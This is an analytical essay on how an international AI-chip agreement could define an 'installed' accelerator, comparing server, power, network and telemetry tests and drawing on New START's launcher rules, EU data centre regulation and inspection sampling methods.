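# When does an AI chip count as installed? Tests based on servers, power, networks and telemetry

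## From delivered chip to working cluster

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Frontier AI development needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them, so proposals for international agreements on AI mostly rest on controlling this hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. A limit can cover every accelerator a country holds, or it can cover only *installed* accelerators, meaning those that form part of working computing capacity, with looser rules for those in storage. The second kind of limit needs a test for whether a chip is installed. Four possible tests are whether the chip sits in a server, draws power, is connected to a high-bandwidth interconnect, or reports through telemetry, the data that hardware sends about its own identity,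 state and activity.

The tests can give different counts for the same machine. Suppose technicians have bolted a rack of 72 accelerators to the floor of a data hall but have not yet connected it to power, coolant or the network. All 72 chips count as installed under the server test, but none count under the power, network or telemetry tests.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, owns many finished racks that went to intermediate warehouses because some of its sites had floor space but too little electricity to switch them on. AWS expected to take in about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion worth every month after that, according to internal emails seen by Business Insider and summarised in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026). TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) explains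 that AWS used to take ownership of a rack only on delivery to a data centre. An Amazon spokesperson defended the change as "best business practice". Microsoft ran into the same power shortage earlier, and TechRadar quoted its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". Large stocks of idle accelerators are therefore a normal result of scarce power, and finding one during an inspection is not evidence of cheating.

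### What depends on the answer

Under a cap on installed chips, the 72 accelerators in the unconnected rack either count toward the cap or sit outside it as the owner's reserve. If the rule counts chips only late in the process, a party could prepare thousands of nearly finished racks and connect them all at once, a rapid move past the limit known in arms control as a breakout. If the rule counts chips early, idle machines in Amazon's warehouses use up its allowance.

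A cap on all chips would apply whether or not they are installed, but enforcing it can still require checking whether they are switched on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, is the most detailed draft of such a cap. It would require monitoring of any group of chips above a set size in one place, whether or not they are networked, so unconnected racks count, even in a warehouse. Broken and surplus chips are treated as working until an international technical body has certified their destruction. Where inspectors cannot establish what hardware is doing, the draft provides for it to stay switched off, and someone then has to confirm that it is off.

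If owners must report their chips, the definition of "installed" affects what they must record and by when. Scher and colleagues propose that each party file a register of its monitored chips within 120 days, including their serial numbers and interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice. But connecting a rack that is already in its hall doesn't involve a move, so if the register were the only record of the rack's status, the owner could connect it and run it for up to 90 days before having to update the entry.

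The size limit in that draft is 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The "total processing performance" used in US export controls multiplies that speed, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building come to exactly 16, which is within the limit, but a third server would exceed it. A 72-chip rack would far exceed it even if its chips were only as fast as H100s, and they are much faster. The unit can't be used to decide whether a chip should be counted as installed, because it depends only on the chip's design. An H100 in a sealed box scores the same as one in the middle of a training run.

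### The parts of a rack

An accelerator leaves the packaging plant as a processor joined to its high-bandwidth memory. It cannot run yet because it has no power supply, no cooling and no general-purpose processor to send it work. A manufacturer first mounts it on a circuit board to make a module. In Nvidia's GB300 generation, one module carries two accelerators and one general-purpose processor. Two modules go into a compute tray, a flat chassis that serves as a server. Cisco's reference design for these systems, published in August 2026, also includes four network cards in each tray, one per accelerator, for traffic to accelerators in other racks. Another card handles traffic to storage and the outside world.

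The rack holds 18 compute trays with a total of 72 accelerators. Nine switch trays sit between the compute trays and hold two switch chips each. Each of the 18 switch chips is linked to every accelerator. Eight power shelves supply the electricity.

The switch trays create the scale-up fabric, the very fast links that let a group of accelerators work almost as one device. Nvidia's version is NVLink. Lambda's *Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* puts the NVLink bandwidth of a GB300 rack at 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator. The scale-out network joins servers or racks into a cluster, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet. In Cisco's design, it gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. The scale-up links are therefore about eighteen times faster, or nine times if the NVLink figure adds together both directions of traffic,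 as Nvidia's figures usually do. A job on 16 accelerators can perform very differently when it is spread over the wrong trays than when it stays inside one fabric, according to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*.

A scale-up network can be smaller than a rack. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters that Meta built from an older Nvidia chip, the A100. In both, the scale-up network connected only the eight accelerators inside each server, and each rack held two servers. A rule that counted racks would therefore have added 16 chips at a time in those clusters, compared with 72 now.

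Connecting just two GB300 racks through the scale-out network, with the redundancy that Cisco recommends, takes 12 large switches and 576 optical cables; sixteen racks take 82 switches and 4,608 cables. A third, much slower network is used for management. It connects to a small separate computer in each tray, the baseboard management controller, which lets operators check the tray's condition and turn it on or off remotely.

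### The order of work

Most of the assembly now happens before the equipment reaches a data centre. Dell supplies the cloud company CoreWeave with integrated, liquid-cooled racks that already hold their 72 accelerators. Cisco's parts list includes the whole rack as a single item, with the scale-out switches, optical transceivers and cables listed separately, to be fitted on site.

NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* covers the rest of the work. Operators of its 72-GPU racks use it to confirm that a deployment is complete. One item is an inventory file for the rack, "obtained from factory". Early in the checklist, operators confirm that the racks are in position, the site has enough electrical capacity and cooling, and every power and network cable is where the plans show it. They then set up the management network and the machines that will control the cluster, and enter all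 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves in the control software.

They switch on a compute tray only after this. If its logs show no errors, they bring up the others. Next they set up the NVLink switches, with the control software that the scale-up fabric needs to work, and a telemetry service that collects data from the fabric. They then update the firmware, which includes cutting and restoring power to the trays twice. The operators install a scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, and submit a test job to check that it finds and uses the right number of accelerators. They measure the bandwidth and delay of the networks. Then, in a stage called burn-in, they run the system at full load and under stress for an extended period while recording temperatures and power consumption. The checklist ends with signatures and a formal handover for production use, after which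 the first real workload can start.

An accelerator's path from packaging plant to production looks like this, with the usual place of each step and the test it bears on:

| Step | Where | Bearing on the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip, then module | Factory | None |
| Compute tray or server | Factory | Meets the server test |
| Rack with switch trays and power shelves | Factory | Scale-up hardware present but idle |
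| Positioning, electrical connection, cooling, cabling | Site | Power available |
| Management network | Site | Tray controllers can report |
| First power-on | Site | Meets the power test |
| Scale-up fabric running | Site | Meets the interconnect test within the rack |
| Scale-out network running | Site | Meets the interconnect test between racks |
| Firmware, test job, load and stress tests | Site | Accelerators report their own activity |
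| Handover and first workload | Site | Meets all four |

These steps don't always happen in the same order. Operators can check the scale-out cabling before switching anything on and test the network much later. A manufacturer that tests whole racks before shipping will already have powered them on in the factory, and perhaps run their NVLink fabric. Telemetry can start before the accelerators are powered on, because the management controller needs very little power and can answer queries while they are still off. "Reports through telemetry" could therefore refer to a time before or after the accelerators are powered on.

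The longest wait can come between finishing a rack and connecting it to power. According to Sunil, one AWS team had no clear forecast of when its incoming racks would get into a data centre. During this wait, the chips count as installed under the server test but only as stored under the others.

The formal handover at the end of the process is a poor legal test of installation, because a rack with power, cooling and a running scale-up fabric can already train or run models. The signatures and administrator training on Nvidia's checklist protect the owner against faults, but the hardware can run without them. An owner who is in a hurry or has something to hide could use the rack and leave the paperwork unfinished indefinitely.

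A chip can become unusable after it has passed its tests. In Meta's two clusters, which held 24,000 accelerators between them, software ran health checks on every server, some of them every five minutes. A server that failed a check became unavailable for new jobs until technicians had fixed it and it had passed all its checks. Serious faults, such as an NVLink error, made it unavailable immediately. Kokolis and colleagues based their account on 11 months of such records. If a chip's legal status changed each time its server went in or out of service, there would be many changes a day across a large site. Any workable definition therefore has to let a chip remain installed while it is briefly out of order, and set a limit on how long that can last.

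### Five questions for each test

Five questions help determine whether inspectors could use each of the four tests, since a test's place in the sequence is a poor guide to whether they could.

1. *Can an outsider observe it?* The distance matters a lot. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 the cooling plant resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. All of this concerns finding a building. Whether one particular rack inside it has been connected is a matter for people or instruments on the spot. Physical inspection of data centres and of chip storage sites is feasible today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot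 be continuous.

2. *Does it track usable computing capacity?* Capacity is presumably the reason for having a limit. A test does badly here if it counts racks that could not run a program this year, and worse if it misses racks that are running one now.

3. *How fast can the status be reversed?* An owner can open a circuit breaker in seconds, whereas connecting a hall that has no electricity supply may have to wait for a substation. Speed in the direction of "installed" sets how much warning the other parties get of a breakout. Speed in the direction of "stored" sets how easily an owner can tidy up before an inspection.

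4. *How costly is it to fake?* Under a cap on installed chips, the cheat wants working accelerators to pass for stored ones. Under a limit on reserves the incentive would run the other way. The cost includes computing time lost to the pretence as well as money, and a disguise that keeps the chips idle has largely done the treaty's work for it.

5. *How much does checking it reveal?* A person who counts trays learns how many trays there are. Detailed records of power use or network traffic could show what the owner is doing with them, and both companies and governments have reasons to keep that private. Scher and colleagues name leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal, and their draft forbids inspectors to carry data or storage devices out of a training facility.

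No agreement in force defines when an accelerator counts as installed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, none of them in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own proposal does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each new chip from fabrication to "installation in a controlled facility", but they do not say when installation is complete. The closest worked example from other equipment is New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, whose negotiators had to settle when a missile launcher counted as deployed.

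## How New START decided that a launcher was deployed

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The two countries signed it in April 2010 to replace START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 and covered land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres (intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs), missiles carried by submarines, and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, a launcher is the device that holds a missile, prepares it and fires it. It can be an underground silo, a vehicle or a submarine tube.

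Nothing has replaced the treaty. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation, and in September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the expiry date. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Just after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. A source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said no dialogue was under way when the six months ran out. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms control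 talks. The treaty's definitions therefore bind nobody now, and their value is as a model for drafting.

### What made a launcher deployed

The definitions are in a Protocol to the treaty, and the US government explained them to the Senate term by term in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The main ones come to this:

| Item | Deployed | Non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher of land-based missiles | Contains a missile, and is not a test launcher, a training launcher or at a space launch facility | Any test or training launcher, any launcher at a space launch facility, and any other launcher with no deployed missile in it |
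| Launcher of submarine missiles | Is on a submarine that has entered the water, contains a missile, and is not for testing or training | Is for testing or training, or has no deployed missile in it |
| Missile | Is in or on a deployed launcher | Is anywhere else |
| Heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons | Any that is not in the next column | A test bomber, or any bomber at a repair or production facility |

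New START counted some bombers and launchers as neither deployed nor non-deployed. Its limits excluded bombers that could carry only non-nuclear weapons. They also excluded soft-site launchers (fixed launchers other than silos) that the owner used for testing, training or space launch.

For missiles, the test was whether the missile was in or on its launcher. The definitions don't mention readiness, alert status or electrical power. If a crew removed every warhead from a missile but left the missile in its silo, both the missile and the silo stayed deployed, although the missile then added nothing to the warhead count. A vehicle carrying a missile was deployed whether it was in its garage or on a forest road, because the treaty did not restrict where deployed mobile launchers could go.

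Whether a launcher contains a missile is a more practical legal test than whether the missile is ready to fire. Removing a missile from a silo is heavy work that other countries have some chance of noticing, but a change of alert status can take minutes and may leave no outward sign.

A country could have used the exclusions to get around the test. A missile in a test launcher did not count as deployed, even though it could presumably fly. The treaty therefore allowed test launchers only at test ranges and limited each silo base to one silo training launcher for each type of missile there. It also limited each country to ten test bombers, a number the negotiators fixed because inspectors had no right to examine them.

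Bombers have no launcher, so the treaty classified them by purpose and location rather than by containment. A nuclear-equipped bomber stopped counting as deployed when it arrived at a repair facility, whatever its fault, but one that broke down at its own air base still counted. Bombers visiting another base kept their status. Under an agreed statement, American bombers awaiting conversion or elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona counted as deployed at their home bases until the work was finished, so even aircraft that might never fly again counted toward the American limit.

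### Three limits

From February 2018, seven years after the treaty came into force, each country could have no more than:

- 700 deployed missiles and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

The plan for the treaty that Presidents Obama and Medvedev set out in July 2009 had only two limits, one on deployed delivery vehicles and one on deployed warheads. During the negotiations the parties added the third, the limit of 800, to guard against breakout. With only the first two, a country could have kept its 700 deployed missiles and bombers, built several hundred empty silos next to a stock of missiles, and stayed within the treaty until it filled the silos.

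The limit of 800 capped that risk. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 empty launchers and non-deployed bombers. If it filled every launcher and brought back every bomber, it would have 800 deployed, about 14% over the limit of 700. It could not go further without building new launchers. Test launchers, bombers under repair and submarines in overhaul all counted toward the 800, so calling a launcher a test launcher did not make room for another one.

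The treaty controlled warheads less tightly. For missiles, it counted the reentry vehicles actually on board. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its reentry vehicles, which the host country kept covered to hide their design. But the treaty neither tracked nor limited warheads removed from deployed missiles, so a country could put them back later. The Arms Control Association notes that START I had not tracked or limited them either.

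The parties agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead. This is an attribution rule, which assigns an item a fixed number whatever it actually holds. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspection of the aircraft would have found none, although the weapons were in storage at or near the air bases. One is a low figure for an aircraft that can carry 16 to 20 weapons. Sixty bombers would have counted as 60 warheads but could have carried 960 to 1,200. The American justification for the low count was that bombers are slow and so a poor choice for a surprise first strike.

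### When an item began to count

A limit on deployed weapons also needs a rule for when new weapons become subject to it. Under New START, a new missile or mobile launcher became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. A silo became subject to it when its door was first installed and closed, a submarine's launchers when the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building.

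Each of these events happens once, usually outdoors or at a factory gate, and none depends on whether the equipment works. A silo with a closed door counted as a launcher even if it had never held a missile. Each country had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, to help the other side follow it by satellite.

Some missiles are kept in a sealed launch canister, a tube used to transport, store and fire them, where inspectors could not easily see them. The treaty treated a canister as containing a missile from the moment it first left the plant where workers had loaded it until the missile was fired or its owner took it out for elimination, so an owner could not claim that a canister on the road was empty.

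Other missiles, including every American type at the time, were moved and stored as separate stages. For these, the treaty counted the first stage as the whole missile. This rule stopped a country from hiding missiles by taking them apart, and kept inspectors from counting a three-stage missile three times.

If a crew removed a missile from its launcher for any reason, including maintenance, both became non-deployed. The owner had to notify the other side within five days, and the change went into a shared database. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on AI chips would allow 90 days between updates of its register.

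A missile in storage was still monitored. Like every other missile, it carried a unique identifier, and it could be kept only at certain types of declared facility, such as a storage depot, a repair plant or the maintenance facility of a missile base. It could spend no more than 30 days in transit between them. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones or had been closed or converted.

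The treaty also had rules on "telemetric information", the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The parties exchanged this data for up to five launches a year, but the rules did not affect whether a missile counted as deployed.

### Ten silos under two treaties

START I used a different rule. Its *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defined a deployed silo launcher as any silo other than a test silo, a training silo or one at a space launch facility. The silo did not have to contain a missile. The main treaty text then counted every deployed launcher as containing one deployed missile. If a crew removed the missile and kept it at the base without replacing it, it still counted as being in the silo.

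START I counted warheads in a similar way. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many, even if it carried fewer. The treaty let the parties lower the number for some types, within limits. If they lowered it by more than two, they had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles on each missile and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

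Suppose a country has ten silos, each with one missile. START I attributes three warheads to this type, but the country has put only one on each missile. The crew then moves two missiles to the base's maintenance facility. Later, two spare missiles arrive at a storage depot from the factory, and builders start work on an eleventh silo. Each row of the table adds to the one before:

| Situation | New START: missiles (limit 700) | New START: warheads (limit 1,550) | New START: launchers (limit 800) | START I: missiles with launchers (limit 1,600) | START I: warheads (limit 6,000) |
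|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten silos loaded | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Two missiles go to maintenance | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Two spares arrive at the depot | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Eleventh silo has its concrete but no door | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Eleventh silo has its door closed | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 33 |

Under New START, removing the two missiles lowers the missile and warhead counts by two each. Under START I, it changes neither count. START I also counts the new silo earlier. That treaty treated a silo as containing a deployed missile once the digging and concrete work were finished or 12 months after the digging began, whichever came first. The country's START I total therefore includes three warheads for the new silo, even though it has never held a missile.

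The START I rule is easier to check, because inspectors can count silos without finding out which are full. A country also gains nothing by rushing to fill an empty silo, since the silo already counts as full. But the rule overstates the force, and a country that empties its silos does not lower its count unless it also destroys or converts them.

New START gave that credit, so it needed the five-day notices and the inspections to show that the silos were empty. It also needed the limit of 800. In the second row of the table, the country has room under the 700 limit for two more missiles and could load them into silos at another base. But the two empty silos still count toward the 800, so the country cannot repeat the move indefinitely. The limit of 800 partly replaced the "deemed full" rule of START I.

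### Ford's objections

Eighteen days after the signing, the American arms control specialist Christopher Ford argued in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010) that the definitions had serious gaps. He invited corrections in case he had misread the text.

One complaint was that the drafting was circular. The Protocol defined a non-deployed launcher as, among other things, one that does not contain a deployed missile, and a deployed missile as one in a deployed launcher. Ford added that the word "deployed" was not defined anywhere by itself.

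The definitions are clumsily worded but not circular. A deployed launcher is defined as one that contains *an ICBM*, not a *deployed* ICBM, and the Protocol defines an ICBM by its range. A reader can therefore determine the launcher's status first, by checking whether it contains a missile and whether any of the exclusions applies, and the missile's status follows from that. Ford also pointed out that the limit of 800 refers to "deployed ICBM launchers" while the Protocol defines "deployed launchers of ICBMs". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* treats the two phrases as synonyms, as the negotiators surely intended.

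Ford's objection about reload missiles was more substantial. The limit of 700 covered missiles in launchers, and the limit of 800 covered launchers. No limit covered missiles outside launchers, so a country could own any number of them, each with as many warheads as it could carry. Ford thought this mattered little for silos, which are in known places under constant watch. He thought it mattered more for mobile launchers, because earlier agreements had recognised that a crew might reload one in under four hours. Russia was building mobile missiles and the United States had none. He imagined a Russian launcher accompanied by a reload vehicle and several spare missiles, all of them legal and uncounted.

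The treaty's defenders could reply that the negotiators deliberately left spare missiles unlimited, as the American analysis acknowledges, and relied on other restrictions. According to the Arms Control Association, spare missiles matter less when launchers are limited, and an agreed statement banned systems designed for rapid reload. The location rules also count against Ford's scenario. A spare missile had to be at a declared facility or in transit between two, so keeping one with a launcher as it moved around the countryside would have broken the treaty. START I had already let a country that eliminated a launcher keep the missile as a non-deployed one, according to the *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*.

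These replies address the convoy, but a country could still build up a large reserve of missiles and keep some of them at the maintenance facilities of its mobile missile bases, where the treaty allowed them. If it decided to abandon the treaty, it could ignore the location rules and load some of the reserve into its empty launchers, which would enlarge its first salvo. It could have up to 100 empty launchers if it already had 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Crews could fire the rest of the reserve later from launchers they had already used.

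Ford's third objection was that a missile launcher on a railway wagon might escape the limits entirely, even with a missile on it. The Protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it, and a railway wagon is not self-propelled, because a locomotive pulls it. Ford was uncertain whether rail launchers would fall under the broader definition of an ICBM launcher, which covers any device intended or used to contain and launch such a missile, because the Protocol had a special definition for mobile launchers and rail launchers did not fit it. Either country could have taken the question to the treaty's consultative commission, but a country that disputed that its new weapon was covered could deploy it while the commission discussed the question.

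As with the wagon, a definition of "server" or "rack" that describes how today's equipment is built can miss equipment that does the same job in a different form.

### From missiles to chips

If the accelerator takes the place of the missile and the server takes the place of the launcher, the terms correspond as follows:

| New START | AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Missile | Accelerator |
| Launcher | Server |
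| Missile in its launcher (deployed) | Accelerator in a server (installed) |
| Missile in storage | Loose accelerator or module in storage |
| Empty launcher | Server chassis without accelerators |
| Number of warheads | H100-equivalents |

H100-equivalents depend only on a chip's design, so they are an attribution rule, closer to START I's warhead numbers than to New START's. This distorts the count less for chips than it did for missiles, because a country can add warheads to a missile but can't add rated speed to an H100. Inspectors would therefore not need to open each chip to apply the cap.

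New START could leave spare missiles unlimited because it limited launchers, and silos and submarines take a long time to build and are hard to hide. In AI hardware, the chips are harder to get than the servers that hold them. Only a few companies can make advanced accelerators, while many firms can assemble a server chassis, which is mostly metal, cooling parts, power supplies and ordinary electronics. A treaty that copied New START directly would limit servers and allow unlimited chips in storage, so a country could stockpile chips and add the servers when it wanted to break out. To give the same protection as New START's limit of 800, an AI treaty would have to limit the total number of chips, including those in storage.

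Electricity complicates this because Amazon has finished server racks waiting in warehouses for power. For an owner in that position, the nearest thing to an empty silo is a place in a data hall with power and cooling. Such places take a long time to build, and the large sites are visible to satellites. A limit on powered places could keep a reserve of chips unusable, as the limit on launchers did for spare missiles. But the protection would last only while power stayed scarce, and data halls, unlike missile silos, have many other lawful uses.

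Missiles and launchers are separate much of the time, and a crew joins them at the base. Accelerators, however, usually arrive at the data centre already in their servers, and often in complete racks. The closest match in New START is a mobile launcher that leaves the factory with its missile already on board. If being in a server were enough for a chip to count as deployed, every rack in Amazon's warehouses would count from the day it left the factory.

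AI chips are also far more numerous than missiles. New START allowed each country up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while just ten of Nvidia's current racks hold 720 accelerators. Notifying another government within five days each time a missile left its silo was manageable. Applying the same rule to each chip that technicians remove for repair would produce a constant stream of notices, too many to check by hand.

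The last difference is that an inspector who finds a chip in a server learns less about what its owner can do with it than one who finds a missile in a silo. By definition, a launcher can prepare and fire the missile inside it, so a loaded launcher was a fair sign of a usable weapon, even if its crew needed time to get it ready. A server can send work to its accelerators only if the building supplies electricity and cooling, and a large training job also needs a network.

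## Test one: the chip is mounted in a server

Under the simplest of the four tests, an accelerator becomes installed when someone mounts it in a server. An inspector can apply this test without instruments or access to the owner's computers. But "mounted in a server" has at least three readings:

- *Chassis version:* the accelerator is inside a server chassis or compute tray, wherever that happens to be.
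- *Rack version:* the chassis is also fixed in a rack.
- *Room version:* the rack also stands in the computer room of a site that the owner has declared.

The three versions disagree about many ordinary situations:

| Situation | Chassis | Rack | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or module in its box | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Finished server in a crate | Installed | Stored | Stored |
| Finished rack in a warehouse | Installed | Installed | Stored |
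| Unconnected rack in a declared hall | Installed | Installed | Installed |
| Server running on a workshop bench | Installed | Stored | Stored |
| Rack running in an undeclared building | Installed | Installed | Stored |
| Cards running in an open frame | Stored | Stored | Stored |

The main advantage of the room version is that it alone excludes Amazon's warehoused racks. But it also excludes a rack running in a hidden building, which is a much worse mistake than counting an idle one. A drafter could fix this by counting every accelerator as installed unless it is at a declared storage site. New START similarly confined non-deployed missiles to certain types of declared facility.

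All three versions miss cards in an open frame. Cryptocurrency miners used to run graphics cards this way, on metal shelving with no chassis. A definition of "server" therefore has to cover anything that holds an accelerator and lets it run.

### What the factory has already assembled

Server manufacturers number the stages of their work. At level 10 they deliver a finished server, with its accelerators, processors, memory and power connections fitted and tested. At level 11 they mount the servers in a rack, add switches, power equipment and cables, and test the rack as a unit. At level 12 they connect several racks, load software, run test jobs across the cluster and then take it apart for shipping. Companies define these levels slightly differently, so a treaty would need its own definitions.

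A level 10 server meets the chassis version of the test before it leaves the factory, and a level 11 rack also meets the rack version. Under the chassis version, a limit on installed chips would be almost the same as a limit on all chips for owners who buy finished servers. A country with large server factories would also use part of its allowance on machines awaiting export.

Level 12 raises a problem for the room version. If the manufacturer's test hall is a declared computer room, the racks count as installed during the test, as stored during the journey, and as installed again at the customer's site. The treaty could exempt test halls, as New START exempted test launchers from its deployed count, but it would then need to limit how many racks a test hall may hold and for how long.

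Not all accelerators arrive in servers. Nvidia has sold the H100 both as a module for purpose-built servers and as a card that fits a standard slot. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy from the chip designer, some from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and some from distributors and resellers.

Suppose one country buys 1,000 crated servers with eight accelerators mounted in each, and another buys 1,000 empty servers and 8,000 loose accelerator cards. The chassis version counts 8,000 installed accelerators in the first country and none in the second. If a technician needs an hour to fill one server, twenty technicians could fill them all in 50 working hours, so the second country is only about a week's work behind the first. A limit based on the chassis version would encourage buyers to choose loose cards.

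### The EU's definition of "installed"

The closest existing legal wording comes from European energy law and resembles the room version. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what data centres must report each year about their energy use and sustainability. It applies to those with an "installed information technology power demand" of at least 500 kilowatts. That demand is the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment "installed in the data centre computer room floor area", which is the space that holds the equipment providing the data centre's IT services.

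Nominal demand depends on a machine's specification, so a rack that is switched off adds as much to the total as one at full load. The definition does not require a connection to electricity or a network, so on a plain reading, an unconnected rack counts once technicians have put it in place in a working hall.

The regulation has a separate term, "rated information technology load", for the load the building can power and cool. If a hall holds racks with a nominal demand of 10 megawatts but can power and cool only 6, its installed demand is 10 megawatts and its rated load is 6. The drafters evidently expected the two numbers to differ, and they used "installed" to describe the equipment in the room.

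The wording does not define "installed" itself, so a rack still on its wheels in the aisle might or might not count. A new hall where no rack has ever run a job is a harder case. The equipment there does not yet provide any IT services, so an owner could argue that the room has no computer room floor area at all. Under the regulation, operators also report only on the period in which a data centre has been operating, so a new building could fill up with racks for months before any of them appeared in a report.

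In energy reports, operators give server capacity for the equipment in place on 31 December, but they use a weighted average for installed power if it changed during the year. Operators have little reason to game an energy report. Under a cap on chips, however, a fixed counting date would encourage owners to remove racks in late December and reinstall them in January. An average would remove that incentive, but it would also let an owner exceed the cap for part of the year.

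The Commission amended the regulation in 2026 to add an energy label for data centres, but the drafts do not appear to contain a new definition of "installed". The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), adds four definitions, all about waste heat, fresh water and cooling systems, and leaves the existing ones unchanged. It lets operators of data centres that have not yet opened report voluntarily, using the figures they expect to achieve after two years. Under the accompanying *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (European Commission, 2026), these operators enter "DESIGN" instead of an opening date. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes in a revised draft from July and does not mention the definition.

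The European Commission published the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

A treaty could borrow the phrase about computer room floor area but not the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold, which is too high. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates imply roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the threshold is about 500 H100-equivalents, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts at 16.

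### Checking serial numbers and opening servers

Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors could check the location of exported chips, and most of their procedure would also work for checking whether chips are installed. The inspectors would be from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, or from private auditors that BIS might accredit.

Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the equipment in each rack, and its shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the inventory and the site's equipment database. They take photographs that record the time and place, and they report any discrepancies.

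Inspectors would do well to sample from both the inventory and the floor. They can discover missing chips by picking serial numbers from the inventory and looking for those chips in the servers. To find chips that the owner never declared, they have to pick positions on the floor and check whether the machines there are in the inventory. Undeclared chips matter most under a cap on installed chips, though floor sampling can find them only in rooms that inspectors can enter.

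The procedure requires a good inventory to check against. BIS's records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are at a site now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres in its Validated End User programme, which gives approved sites easier access to controlled chips, must keep them and report twice a year. A treaty would need something closer to Scher and colleagues' register, with each chip's position added.

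The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Let *f* be the share of servers whose contents do not match the inventory, and *n* the number that inspectors open at random. In a large hall, the chance that they find at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one server in ten has a mismatch, inspectors who open 29 have a 95% chance of finding one. If the rate is one in a hundred, they have to open 299 for the same chance. A hall with 250 of Nvidia's current racks has 4,500 compute trays and 18,000 accelerators, so even a 1% mismatch could involve 180 accelerators.

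An inspector can read the label on the front of a tray in seconds. To open a tray in Nvidia's current racks, a technician has to slide it out, which cuts its power, coolant and NVLink connections and stops whatever was running on it. The inspector then sees the tubing, the labels on the boards and the metal cold plates that cover the accelerators, and would have to dismantle the cooling to see the chips themselves. Owners would reasonably object to inspectors opening 299 trays in a working hall, so inspectors might open a few and read the labels on the rest.

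Video could reduce travel. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the hall and open racks or servers when the auditor tells them to. Avellar and Grunewald consider this weaker than a visit, because an owner could stage the scene or replace the feed with AI-generated video. Unpredictable instructions make both harder.

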